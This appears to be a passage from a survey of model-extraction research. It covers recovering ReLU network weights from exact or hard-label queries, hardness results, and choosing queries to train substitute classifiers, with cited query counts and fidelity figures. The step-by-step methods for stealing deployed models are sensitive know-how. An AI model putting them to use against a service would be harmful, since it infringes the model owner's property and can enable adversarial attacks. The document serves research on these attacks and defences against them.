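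A learner could find the kinks by binary search, but exact answers allow a faster method. Queries at 0 and 0.1 return 12 and 11.7, which gives the line 12 − 3x. Queries at 2 and 2.1 return 8 and 7.9, which gives 10 − x. The two lines cross at x = 1, where both equal 9, and a fifth query confirms the kink there. If the learner had started with 0 and 5, the lines 12 − 3x and 2x − 2 would have crossed at x = 2.8 with a value of 3.6. The network returns 7.2 there, so the interval must contain more than one kink and the learner has to search a shorter one. Jagielski and colleagues devised this test, which locates a kink to more than 20 bits of precision with a fixed number of queries, whereas binary search needs more queries for every additional bit.

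In a network with d inputs and a single layer of such neurons, each neuron switches along a flat boundary. A random line through the input space crosses every boundary once, so searching along it finds all the neurons. At each crossing, the difference between the gradients on the two sides gives the neuron's incoming weights, as in the earlier gradient example. If the service doesn't report gradients, the learner can compute one from d + 1 ordinary queries on the same linear piece.

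### Query counts for trained networks

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between the inputs and the outputs. (Papers that also count the output layer call these two-layer networks.) Their main targets classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images.

For d inputs and h neurons, finding the kinks takes on the order of h log h queries, and measuring the incoming weights takes on the order of dh. Finding which side of its kink each neuron is active on takes three queries per neuron, and recovering the output layer takes no new queries. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, dh is about 100,000 while h log₂ h is only 896, so nearly all the queries are for measuring weights. The reported counts fit this, at about twelve queries per parameter throughout, from 150,000 queries for 12,500 parameters to 1.2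 million for 100,000. At Amazon's 2019 price, 1.2 million queries would cost $120.

The copies of the smaller networks agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images, and copies with 100,000 parameters agreed on 99.98%. The remaining errors arose because roughly one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight also makes the estimate of the neuron's constant term wrong, which affects the neuron on every input. Jagielski and colleagues corrected much of this error by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the other parameters. With 4.8 million queries, this brought fidelity to 99.31% for a network of 400,000 parameters.

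The method needs the logits as 64-bit numbers. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing the logits, hiding some of them or returning only labels defeats it. The network must also have fewer neurons than input coordinates, so that the learner can find an input that brings every neuron to its switching point and then push the neurons up or down one at a time. The output changes only when a push turns a neuron on, which shows the direction that activates that neuron.

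Deeper networks are harder to recover because the learner controls the inputs to the second hidden layer only indirectly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recover one layer at a time. Once they know the first layer, they can compute its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first. Small errors in one layer grow in the next, so they have to recover each layer very precisely.

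They used three million queries to copy a one-hidden-layer network with 100,480 weights. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most 0.00000004 on any input with pixel values in the normal range. When they ran the earlier method on a network of the same size, it used 1.2 million queries, but the copy's output was off by as much as 34. A copy can thus agree with the target on test labels and still have large numerical errors on other inputs.

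The largest error in any recovered weight was about 2⁻²⁹. Specifying 100,480 weights to 29 binary digits takes about 2.9 million bits, and each 64-bit answer carries at most 64 bits, so the counting bound is about 45,000 queries. The attack used about 65 times as many. For linear classifiers with hard labels, measured query counts were within 11% of the corresponding bound, so this attack may have much more room for improvement.

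### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

These experiments relied on trained networks having kinks that are easy to tell apart. A proof for every network has to deal with neurons that nearly cancel. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, give an example with three neurons:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w) − max(0, 2x − 2a − w).

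This function is zero except between a and a + w, where it forms a small tent of height w/2. The slope is zero on both sides of the tent, so it gives binary search and the crossing-lines test no information about where the tent is. Finding the tent takes on the order of 1/w queries, as with the short intervals that made labels so uninformative.

A narrow tent is also low, however, so missing it adds little error to an approximate copy. The mean squared error from leaving it out is proportional to the cube of its width. To make the error a thousand times smaller, the learner has to find tents that are ten times narrower, which takes about ten times as many queries.

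Chen and colleagues prove that a learner can approximate any network with one hidden layer using a number of queries and a running time that are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and 1/ε, where ε is the mean squared error on Gaussian inputs. The algorithm divides a random line into equal intervals and uses the differences between the network's gradients on those intervals as candidate neurons. Nearly identical neurons may be impossible to separate, but two neurons or a linear function can replace a whole cluster of them. Linear regression then finds how to combine the candidates.

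Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, instead recover networks exactly, on the assumption that their weights avoid certain coincidences. A parameter δ measures how far the network is from such a coincidence, for example from having two kinks in the same place. With one hidden layer of h neurons, the number of queries is of order

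dh + h log(1/δ).

The learner doesn't need to know h in advance. It also doesn't need to know which way the neurons face, because reversing a neuron changes the network only by a linear function. In the opening example, 3 max(0, 4 − x) equals 3 max(0, x − 4) + 12 − 3x, so a learner that guesses the wrong direction can correct the copy by adding 12 − 3x.

The theorem excludes the tent because the pieces to its left and right are the same function, so the tent doesn't contradict the logarithm in this bound. A tiny random change to the weights would give those pieces slightly different slopes, and with exact answers, binary search could use the difference to find the tent quickly. Daniely and Granot show that random changes of up to 2⁻ᵈ are almost always enough to make a network satisfy their assumption. For 784 inputs, though, adding 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ to an ordinary weight wouldn't change its 64-bit representation.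 Real servers can't provide the precision this argument needs, although many trained networks may satisfy the assumption without any change.

Their result for two hidden layers relies on the shape of the boundaries where neurons switch. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat, while a second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. The learner can therefore tell the two apart and recover the first layer before the second. The theorem requires that the first hidden layer be no wider than the input and that the output respond whenever any first-layer neuron's output changes. Most networks meet the second condition if their second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first, but many classifiers narrow toward the output.

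| Source | Network | Answer | Main assumptions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 64-bit logits | known architecture, fewer neurons than inputs | 1.2 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 weights | 64-bit output | known architecture | 3.0 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 2 hidden layers, 4,020 weights | 64-bit output | known architecture | 370,000 |
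| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 3 hidden layers, 1,110 weights | 64-bit output | known architecture | 230,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, any width | exact output | approximate copy, Gaussian inputs | polynomial in network size and 1/ε |
| Daniely and Granot | 1 hidden layer, any width | exact output | no coincidences among weights | order dh + h log(1/δ) |
| Daniely and Granot | 2 hidden layers | exact output | as above, plus a narrow first layer and a responsive output | polynomial in network size and log(1/δ) |

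The deeper networks in these experiments were small but took many queries for their size. The network with three hidden layers needed about 200 queries per weight, compared with 30 for the large network with one hidden layer.

### What random examples can't do efficiently

Learning from random examples alone seems much harder, even with one hidden layer. When Chen and colleagues published their algorithm, the known lower bounds covered only restricted kinds of learning algorithm or depended on other special assumptions. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote only that their theorem "suggests" a separation between queries and random examples.

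*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a conditional proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian examples with a small amount of random noise in the labels. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

The proof starts from functions that rise and fall like a wave along one secret direction. A layer of ReLUs can approximate such a wave with a zigzag. Random inputs in many dimensions fall at scattered points of the wave, so their labels look like noise to a learner that doesn't know the direction. A learner that chooses its inputs can move along one axis and see how fast the output rises and falls. The faster the output oscillates, the larger that coordinate of the secret direction is.

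The separation is about computing time. A moderate number of random examples may contain enough information to identify a good copy, but if the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can extract it. The two theorems' settings also differ slightly, because the hardness result includes noise while the query algorithm receives exact answers.

### A network that takes four billion queries

Choosing the inputs helps little when the network almost always returns the same answer. Jagielski and colleagues prove that copying some networks exactly takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where k is the number of relevant inputs and p is the number of values each can take.

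Take images with 8-bit pixels, so p = 256, and let the output depend on k = 4 of them. For each of these pixels, three neurons form a tent that equals 1 at one secret value and 0 at the other 255. A neuron in a second hidden layer adds up the four tents and returns

max(0, t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ − 3).

The result is 1 if all four pixels have their secret values, and 0 otherwise. This turns the network into a password check with 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 possible passwords, which the learner has to try one by one. At Amazon's 2019 price, the full search would cost about $430,000, and a fifth pixel would multiply the cost by 256.

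The network has only 13 hidden neurons and contains a 32-bit secret. Logits don't help, because they are zero for every wrong guess. The guarantee for two hidden layers doesn't apply, because a change in the first layer rarely affects the output. But as with the 20-bit password, a copy that always returns 0 has almost perfect fidelity on random images.

### Learning from averages

Other lower bounds apply to learners that use their data only through statistical queries. Each query returns an average over the inputs, possibly with a small error, such as how often the label is 1 when a certain pixel is bright. Many standard methods need only such averages. Gradient descent, for example, adjusts a network's weights using an average over a batch of examples.

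*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) studies networks with random weights whose neurons return only the sign of a weighted sum of their inputs. It shows that the networks' learnability by statistical-query algorithms falls exponentially with depth. In a sufficiently deep random network, the outputs on any small group of inputs behave almost like independent coin tosses. The averages these algorithms rely on are then nearly the same for every such network, so the algorithms can learn almost nothing from them.

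*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to many other kinds of neuron. For depth L, the number of statistical queries is at least e^(cL) for some positive constant c. The bound doesn't specify c, so it doesn't give a query count for, say, a ten-layer network.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that most methods that train a substitute also face this difficulty. Their own method for recovering weights avoids it by comparing exact answers at neighbouring inputs to find the kink between them, which averaging over many inputs would blur. However, the theorems apply to networks with random weights, and a trained classifier's weights are far from random. In the 2019 paper's experiments, even random networks were learnable when they had few layers. The bounds therefore don't show that gradient descent will fail to copy an ordinary image classifier.

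### Networks that contain a cipher

Some deeper networks can't be learned efficiently, even when the learner chooses its queries and gets exact answers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves this using pseudorandom functions from cryptography. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these bits from coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs.

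An efficient learner can't copy a ReLU network that computes a pseudorandom function, because a good copy would predict the function's outputs on new inputs, and no efficient algorithm can tell those outputs from random ones. The paper shows that six hidden layers are enough to compute such a function under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which also underlies some encryption systems. Under another standard assumption, learning with errors, some fixed number of layers is enough.

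This is a stronger obstacle than the four-pixel password because it also rules out efficient approximate copies. The difficulty is computational. With a 256-bit key, a little over 256 yes/no answers would usually leave only one key that fits, but the learner has no efficient way to find it among the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued in 2020 that ordinary networks should be far easier to attack than ciphers. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand inputs chosen by an attacker, whereas developers train networks to be accurate. This is a reason to expect extraction to work on typical networks, but it can't be used to estimate how many queries it takes to extract a particular one.

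### The dispute over hard labels

When a service returns only a label, the learner can't see the slope change at most kinks, because all the inputs near them get the same label. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) instead look for kinks in the boundary between two classes.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs, x and y, returns "car" when y is greater than f(x) and "dog" otherwise, where f is the function from the opening example. The boundary between the classes is then the graph of f, which has slopes of −3, −1 and 2 and bends at x = 1 and x = 4. The learner can find points on the boundary by binary search and follow it until its direction changes. Locating one point to 40 bits of precision takes about 40 queries. If the service returned y − f(x) instead, one query would give the height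 of the boundary at that x.

Another group's earlier hard-label method used polynomially many queries but exponential computing time, because it tried every combination of directions in which the neurons might face. The largest networks that group targeted had four hidden neurons. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues claimed a method that needed only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a network that classified CIFAR-10 images and had 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Trying every combination of directions for just one of its 256-neuron layers would have taken 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

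Even an ideal method would need at least 5.6 million queries to recover the network's 935,370 parameters to 20 binary digits each, because each answer is one of ten class labels and carries at most 3.3 bits.

The 2024 paper states that the attack misses any neuron that does not affect the class boundary, but that such neurons are unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disagree in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. They found that some neurons in accurate trained networks stay on for almost every input. The number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grows exponentially with network depth.

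For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x + 100) never switches off if x always lies between 0 and 1. In a deep layer, earlier neurons limit the values of x, so the learner can't send x = −101. The learner also can't ignore the neuron, because it still passes x + 100 to the next layer, and omitting that term causes errors in everything recovered afterward.

Ito and colleagues get around this by using the bends of neurons in the next layer. These bends show the combined effect of the neurons that are always on, which is all a copy needs as long as those neurons stay on. The copy may be wrong on the rare inputs that turn any of them off. The objection from Ito and colleagues therefore undermines the 2024 claim that every parameter of a deep network can be recovered with polynomial effort, but approximate copying is still possible.

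To find out which way a neuron faces, the 2024 method starts from 100 to 1,000 bends and follows the class boundary in both directions from each. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026), the 2024 experiments on trained networks did this step with access to the network's internal values. The result for 935,370 parameters therefore doesn't show that labels alone were enough. A later version of the 2024 paper added a complete extraction from labels alone, but only for an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training.

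Their replacement compares the angles between each neuron's recovered weights and the class boundary on either side of a bend. It reuses bends the learner has already found, so it usually needs no extra queries. With 50 bends per neuron, it correctly determined the direction of 506 of the 510 neurons in a network trained on MNIST.

| Source | Hidden neurons | What the learner could use | Main assumptions | Claimed cost |
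|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hard-label method | up to 4 in two layers | labels | two classes, restricted architectures | polynomial queries, exponential time |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 832 in four layers | labels, plus internal values for the neurons' directions | known architecture, every neuron's bends can be found | polynomial queries and time |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 64 or 96 in four or six layers | labels | known architecture, high-precision computation | usually no extra queries for directions |

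The 2026 copies matched their targets' labels on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. Ito and colleagues drew these inputs at random from a Gaussian distribution, although the targets were trained on images of digits and clothing. The earlier copies of a clothing classifier had quite different fidelity on random noise and on photographs, so the 98% agreement on random inputs doesn't show how well the new copies imitate their targets on real images.

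### Unknown architectures and other kinds of network

Most of these methods assume that the learner knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover both the architecture and the weights when the service returns raw outputs. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. If a layer has ten neurons and the learner guesses 13, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Shen and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret is not a promising way to protect a model.

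Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, have more structure to discover. They slide a small filter, such as a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across the image, and each position of that filter acts as a neuron connected to only nine pixels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer the filter's size from the positions of the nonzero weights and its step length from the distance between neighbouring groups of these weights. The method works with either raw outputs or hard labels, because both yield the same weight vectors. They report recovering the architecture of every network they tested with only a few more queries than they needed to recover its weights.

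Other researchers have studied networks with a different kind of neuron. A parametric ReLU, or PReLU, multiplies a negative input by a number learned in training, usually between 0 and 1, instead of setting it to zero. The learner can still recover weights from the kinks in the function. But because a neuron is never completely off, the usual test can't determine on which side of the kink its input is positive. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, find both that side and the learned number by comparing the linear functions on the two sides of the kink. For example, if a lone neuron produces a slope of 2 on one side and 0.2 on the other, its input is positive where the slope is 2, and its learned number is 0.1.

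Their attack also works when the service returns only the top few probability scores, and they give polynomial bounds on the number of queries and the computing time it needs. It fails on networks where a layer is much wider than the one before it. They found the same limitation in the earlier attacks on ReLU networks.

All these methods need the network to compute a function made of linear pieces. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered this the only fundamental assumption behind their 2020 attack. Many large language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which have no kinks to find.

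## Choosing queries for trained substitute classifiers

To train a substitute, the learner collects the target's answers on some inputs and trains its own model on them, relying on the two models to agree on other inputs as well. This can work with hard labels and an unknown architecture, whereas recovering a network's weights requires precise answers and a piecewise-linear network. The substitute isn't guaranteed to match the target on new inputs, so researchers have to measure its fidelity or accuracy on a test set.

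The simplest way to choose the inputs is at random. A more sophisticated method is worth using only if it beats random selection with the same number of queries. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) uses the same baseline, defining label efficiency as reaching a given target with fewer labels than random sampling needs.

### The query-and-retrain loop

Most adaptive methods follow the same loop. The learner queries the target on a small random batch of inputs, trains a substitute on the answers, and uses the substitute to score the inputs it hasn't yet queried. It then sends the highest-scoring batch to the target, retrains the substitute on all the answers so far, and repeats the process from the scoring step until the query budget runs out. Scoring uses no queries because the learner runs its own model.

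In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used 20% of each query budget to check the substitute during training and 10% for the first batch. With a budget of 10,000, this left 7,000 queries to choose in ten batches of 700. They retrained the substitute from scratch after each batch.

### Scoring the candidates

Suppose a substitute for the earlier cat, dog and fox classifier gives the following probabilities for three pictures that the learner hasn't queried.

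| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | 1 minus top probability | Gap between top two | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Uncertainty sampling queries the input about which the substitute is least certain. The last three columns show common measures of that uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the classes. For picture A, it is 0.50 × 1 + 0.49 × 1.03 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 1.07. Uncertainty sampling would query picture B if it used entropy or the top probability, but picture A if it used the gap between the top two classes.

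The k-centre method instead selects for variety, choosing the input whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of every input already queried. If the learner has queried one picture, and the substitute gives it probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the squared distances are 0.05 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.40 for C. The method therefore selects C, which ranks last on all three uncertainty scores.

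A learner can also train several substitutes and query the inputs on which they disagree most, which is called query by committee. One measure of disagreement is the expected information, which is the entropy of the committee's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Suppose one member predicts with 100% probability that a picture shows a cat, and another predicts with 100% probability that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit, and each member's own prediction has zero entropy, so the expected information is one bit. If both members predict 50–50, the average is the same, but each member's entropy is also one bit, so the expected information is zero. *Prediction of Runtime Parameters of Parallel Chemistry Applications* (2026) lists two more scores, one estimating how much an answer would change the model's parameters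 and the other how much it would reduce the model's error.

Pal and colleagues also used DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a model give it a different label. If a small change is enough, the image lies close to the substitute's boundary. The learner sends only the original image to the target. Many images near the boundary may be almost alike, so Pal and colleagues tried making a shortlist with DeepFool and then picking a varied batch from it with k-centre.

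### Growing a query set from a few images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute model for reconnaissance, to generate adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that cause a wrong answer). The learner received only hard labels and began with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.

After each round of training, their method adds a slightly altered copy of every image in the set, shifted in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output. The target then labels the new images. The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and 51,200 after nine. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by adding only a fixed number of images per round after the first few. For example, three doublings followed by six rounds of 400 new images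 take 3,200 queries in total.

Papernot and colleagues used their substitute to make adversarial examples, and a network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. These figures don't measure fidelity, and the method wasn't designed to produce an accurate copy. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made this way are much less accurate than those from other extraction methods.

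Substitutes trained on the target's answers to Gaussian noise failed to learn, but training on random photographs works much better. Pal and colleagues compared adversarial examples from substitutes trained on random photographs with those from the doubling method. The photographs gave higher success rates against all three targets: 49.8% versus 40.3% for digits, 85.8% versus 82.6% for CIFAR-10 and 93.4% versus 84.8% for traffic signs.

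### Public images as a query pool

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed in *Knockoff Nets* that query images need not resemble the target's training data. Random images from a different source produced a well-performing copy, even when the copy had a different architecture from the target. The researchers estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could be made for as little as $30. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the *Knockoff Nets* experiments covered four image collections: everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and eye scans.

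The conditions favoured the attack. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the service returned all the class probabilities, the queries came from the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the substitute started from a publicly available pretrained network.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to select queries adaptively. The learner drew more images from categories that had earned high rewards. Rewards were higher, for example, when the substitute's predictions differed more from the target's answers. They report that this improved query efficiency only "in certain settings". The method also required category labels for the image pool.

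Pal and colleagues did not use category labels. They drew queries from a pool of 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs for image classifiers and 89,000 Wikipedia passages for text classifiers. The target returned hard labels, and the substitute had the target's architecture but not its training data. They compared random selection with selection by several scores, at budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. *Model Extraction and Active Learning* (Shukla, 2020), a thesis from the same project, added a clothing classifier. The table gives the fidelity in per cent on the target's test data.

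| Target's task | Random, 10,000 | k-centre, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | k-centre, 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.6 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.4 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.7 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 93.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.5 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
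| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.7 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| News (AG News) | 74.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 |

The table uses k-centre throughout because a copier can't know in advance which strategy will work best, although Pal and colleagues emphasize that at least one active strategy beat random selection for every target. K-centre beat random selection by an average of about 3.5 percentage points at 10,000 queries and 3.2 points at 30,000. Choosing it still benefits from hindsight, because it turned out to be one of the most reliable strategies. Another strategy, which combined DeepFool with k-centre, did 2.2 points worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries.

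The savings in queries vary just as much. On clothing, k-centre did about as well with 10,000 queries as random selection did with 25,000. On CIFAR-10, k-centre reached 70.95% with 15,000 queries, and interpolating between the random results suggests that random selection would need about 19,000 to match it. Binary search on a threshold saved far more, replacing millions of random examples with twenty chosen queries.

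Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the IMDB reviews, random selection scored 78.8% with 15,000 queries but 74.7% with 20,000, even though more queries should raise the score. Pal and colleagues give one figure for each setting, without a margin of error.

The form of the model's answers mattered more than the choice of images. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, fidelity rose from 64.2% to 77.3% when the model returned all the class probabilities instead of a hard label. With hard labels and random images, it took 30,000 queries to reach about the same fidelity.

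Pal and colleagues also sent the digit classifier 100,000 images of uniform random noise, and the substitute agreed with the target on only 20.6% of the test images. Shukla explains this by the target's labels for the noise images, which were 6 for 96.04% of them, 4 for 2.74% and 5 for 1.21%. An answer with these frequencies carries about 0.28 bits on average, compared with a maximum of 3.3 bits when all ten digits are equally likely. The other seven digits never appeared, so the substitute had no examples of them.

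### Marich and smaller budgets

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) combines three selection rules to reduce the number of queries. It shortlists the inputs with the highest entropy, narrows the list to a varied set, and then keeps the inputs in that set closest to earlier queries on which the substitute had matched the target worst. The target returns only hard labels, and the queries come from a public dataset that differs from the target's training data.

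They compared Marich with random selection, k-centre and the three uncertainty measures at equal query budgets. The table gives average task accuracy in per cent. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters, ResNet is a type of neural network for images, and BERT is a language model, used here to sort news articles.

| Target | Substitute | Query pool | Queries | Random | Best standard score | Marich |
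|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on digits | Logistic regression | EMNIST | 1,863 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 74.0 |
| Logistic regression on digits | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 69.2 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| Convolutional network on digits | Convolutional network | EMNIST | 1,863 or 6,317 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 56.1 |
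| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained ResNet18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 71.7 |
| BERT on BBC News | Pretrained BERT | AG News | 474 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 85.5 |

The paper gives two different query counts for the third experiment. Its text also reports an accuracy of 86.8% for the second experiment, which is higher than the figure in its tables.

Marich's lead over random selection ranges from just over one point to 27. The two experiments on the ResNet used the same target, pool and budget but different substitutes. Marich led by 15 points with an ordinary convolutional network but by only 1.2 points with a pretrained ResNet18, where the results of random selection had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A substitute already trained on images may gain little from better-chosen queries, though the two substitutes also differed in architecture.

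Several standard scores did worse than random selection. K-centre reached 56.3%, 13 points below random, when the target was logistic regression and the pool was CIFAR-10. It was also about six points below random on BERT, but the results of random selection varied so much there that the difference means little.

Karmakar and Basu tuned Marich's batch sizes separately for each experiment. A real copier would also need queries for this tuning, but the counts in the table cover only a single extraction. Karmakar and Basu didn't compare Marich with Pal and colleagues' full method because, they said, it needs the whole list of probabilities, but Pal and colleagues ran their main experiments with hard labels.

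How the learner trains its substitute can matter more than either group's method of selecting queries. Both groups queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with random ImageNet images and received hard labels. In Karmakar and Basu's experiment, the target was 91.8% accurate and the convolutional copy 40.7%, so the copy's fidelity can't have exceeded 48.9%. Pal and colleagues measured a fidelity of 63.8% with a slightly larger budget. This difference is larger than nearly every gain from active selection in their experiments, and the networks and training procedures probably account for most of it.

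### Training a generator to find disagreements

Data-free extraction does not use a pool. The learner trains a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The target and the substitute both classify each image. The learner adjusts the substitute to agree more closely with the target, then adjusts the generator to produce images on which the two models disagree. D-ADD notes that other versions instead train the generator to produce images that receive a confident prediction.

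Like an equivalence query, the generator supplies inputs on which the copy is wrong. It could find these inputs faster than random testing by learning where the copy tends to make mistakes.

However, training the generator takes many queries. Its first images are close to noise, so they reveal little about how the target classifies real photographs. Karmakar and Basu estimate that getting past this stage takes almost a million queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

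To improve the generator, the learner also needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel. It can compute the substitute's contribution, but it has to estimate the target's by altering the image and querying again. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so measuring each one's effect separately takes 3,073 queries per image, or more than 300,000 for 100 images. Altering all the pixels together in one random direction takes only one extra query but gives a very rough estimate. With hard labels, a small alteration usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the learner finds out almost nothing about how to adjust the image.

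According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the data-free methods MAZE and DFME need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. A learner that can find a suitable public dataset therefore has little reason to train a generator.

### What these methods keep from learning theory

Uncertainty sampling resembles binary search, because both query inputs near the current estimate of the boundary. In binary search, the learner also knows that the true boundary lies within the remaining interval, but a trained substitute is only one of the models that fit the answers. Shukla reports that the substitutes' training error fell close to zero, but other networks could fit the same answers and still disagree with the target, or with each other, on new inputs.

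A target on the interval from 0 to 1 might return 1 above 0.5, except between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0 everywhere else. A substitute trained on the answers at 0 and 1 might have a single boundary near 0.5. Uncertainty sampling then keeps querying around 0.5 and never finds the exception, so the copy is wrong on 10% of uniformly distributed inputs. Twenty random queries would have about an 88% chance of hitting the exception at least once. The k-centre score may not help either, because it compares the substitute's predictions, which are almost the same at 0.85 and 0.95.

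A committee comes closer to a version space because its members can be different models that fit the answers. But if they all learned the same single boundary, they would agree on the label of 0.85 and also miss the exception. A label is certain only when every remaining hypothesis gives it, and a committee includes only a few of those hypotheses.

Querying in batches also loses some efficiency, just as fixing the threshold queries in advance did compared with binary search. The loss may be much smaller for neural networks, because 700 varied images can test many parts of the boundary at once. When Pal and colleagues increased the number of rounds from ten to twenty with a budget of 10,000 queries, fidelity rose by 0.9 points on digits and by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

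Early batches have another weakness, because a poorly trained substitute chooses them. Writing about uncertainty sampling in 1994, David Lewis and William Gale warned that without a good initial classifier, finding examples of a rare class may take a long period of random sampling. Shukla's experiments on ordinary active learning, which used inputs from the task's own data and correct labels, also suggest that uncertainty is a poor guide at first. On Fashion-MNIST, uncertainty sampling was 3.2 points less accurate than random selection with 100 labels and 1.8 points less accurate with 500, but 2.2 points more accurate with 2,000. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less accurate with 1,000 and 5,000 labels, but about 1.8 points more accurate with 20,000.

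One active method, k-centre, started well on CIFAR-10, where it was 3.5 points ahead of random selection with 1,000 labels. On Fashion-MNIST with 500 labels, however, random selection beat uncertainty sampling, k-centre and DeepFool, and lost only to the combination of k-centre and DeepFool. Shukla concludes that no single technique suits every dataset and budget.

Karmakar and Basu derive Marich's selection rule from a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the copy's predicted probabilities are from the target's. The theorem bounds the divergence by the copy's average loss (its penalty for giving the target's answers a low probability) minus the entropy of the copy's predictions. But in the proof they assume that the copy's entropy is no larger than the target's, which needn't be true.

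Suppose the target always gives the same label to the same input, and a two-class copy always assigns that label a probability of 0.9. The average loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the entropy of the copy's predictions is about 0.33. The bound on the divergence is then −0.22, but a divergence can't be negative. Marich's measured gains don't depend on this proof, but the theorem can't guarantee that the copy will be close to the target, and it doesn't give the number of queries the method needs.

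### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use adaptive selection. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling as one of its two extraction procedures. This shows that researchers still consider the 2019 method a useful benchmark, but not how much the adaptive sampling contributes.

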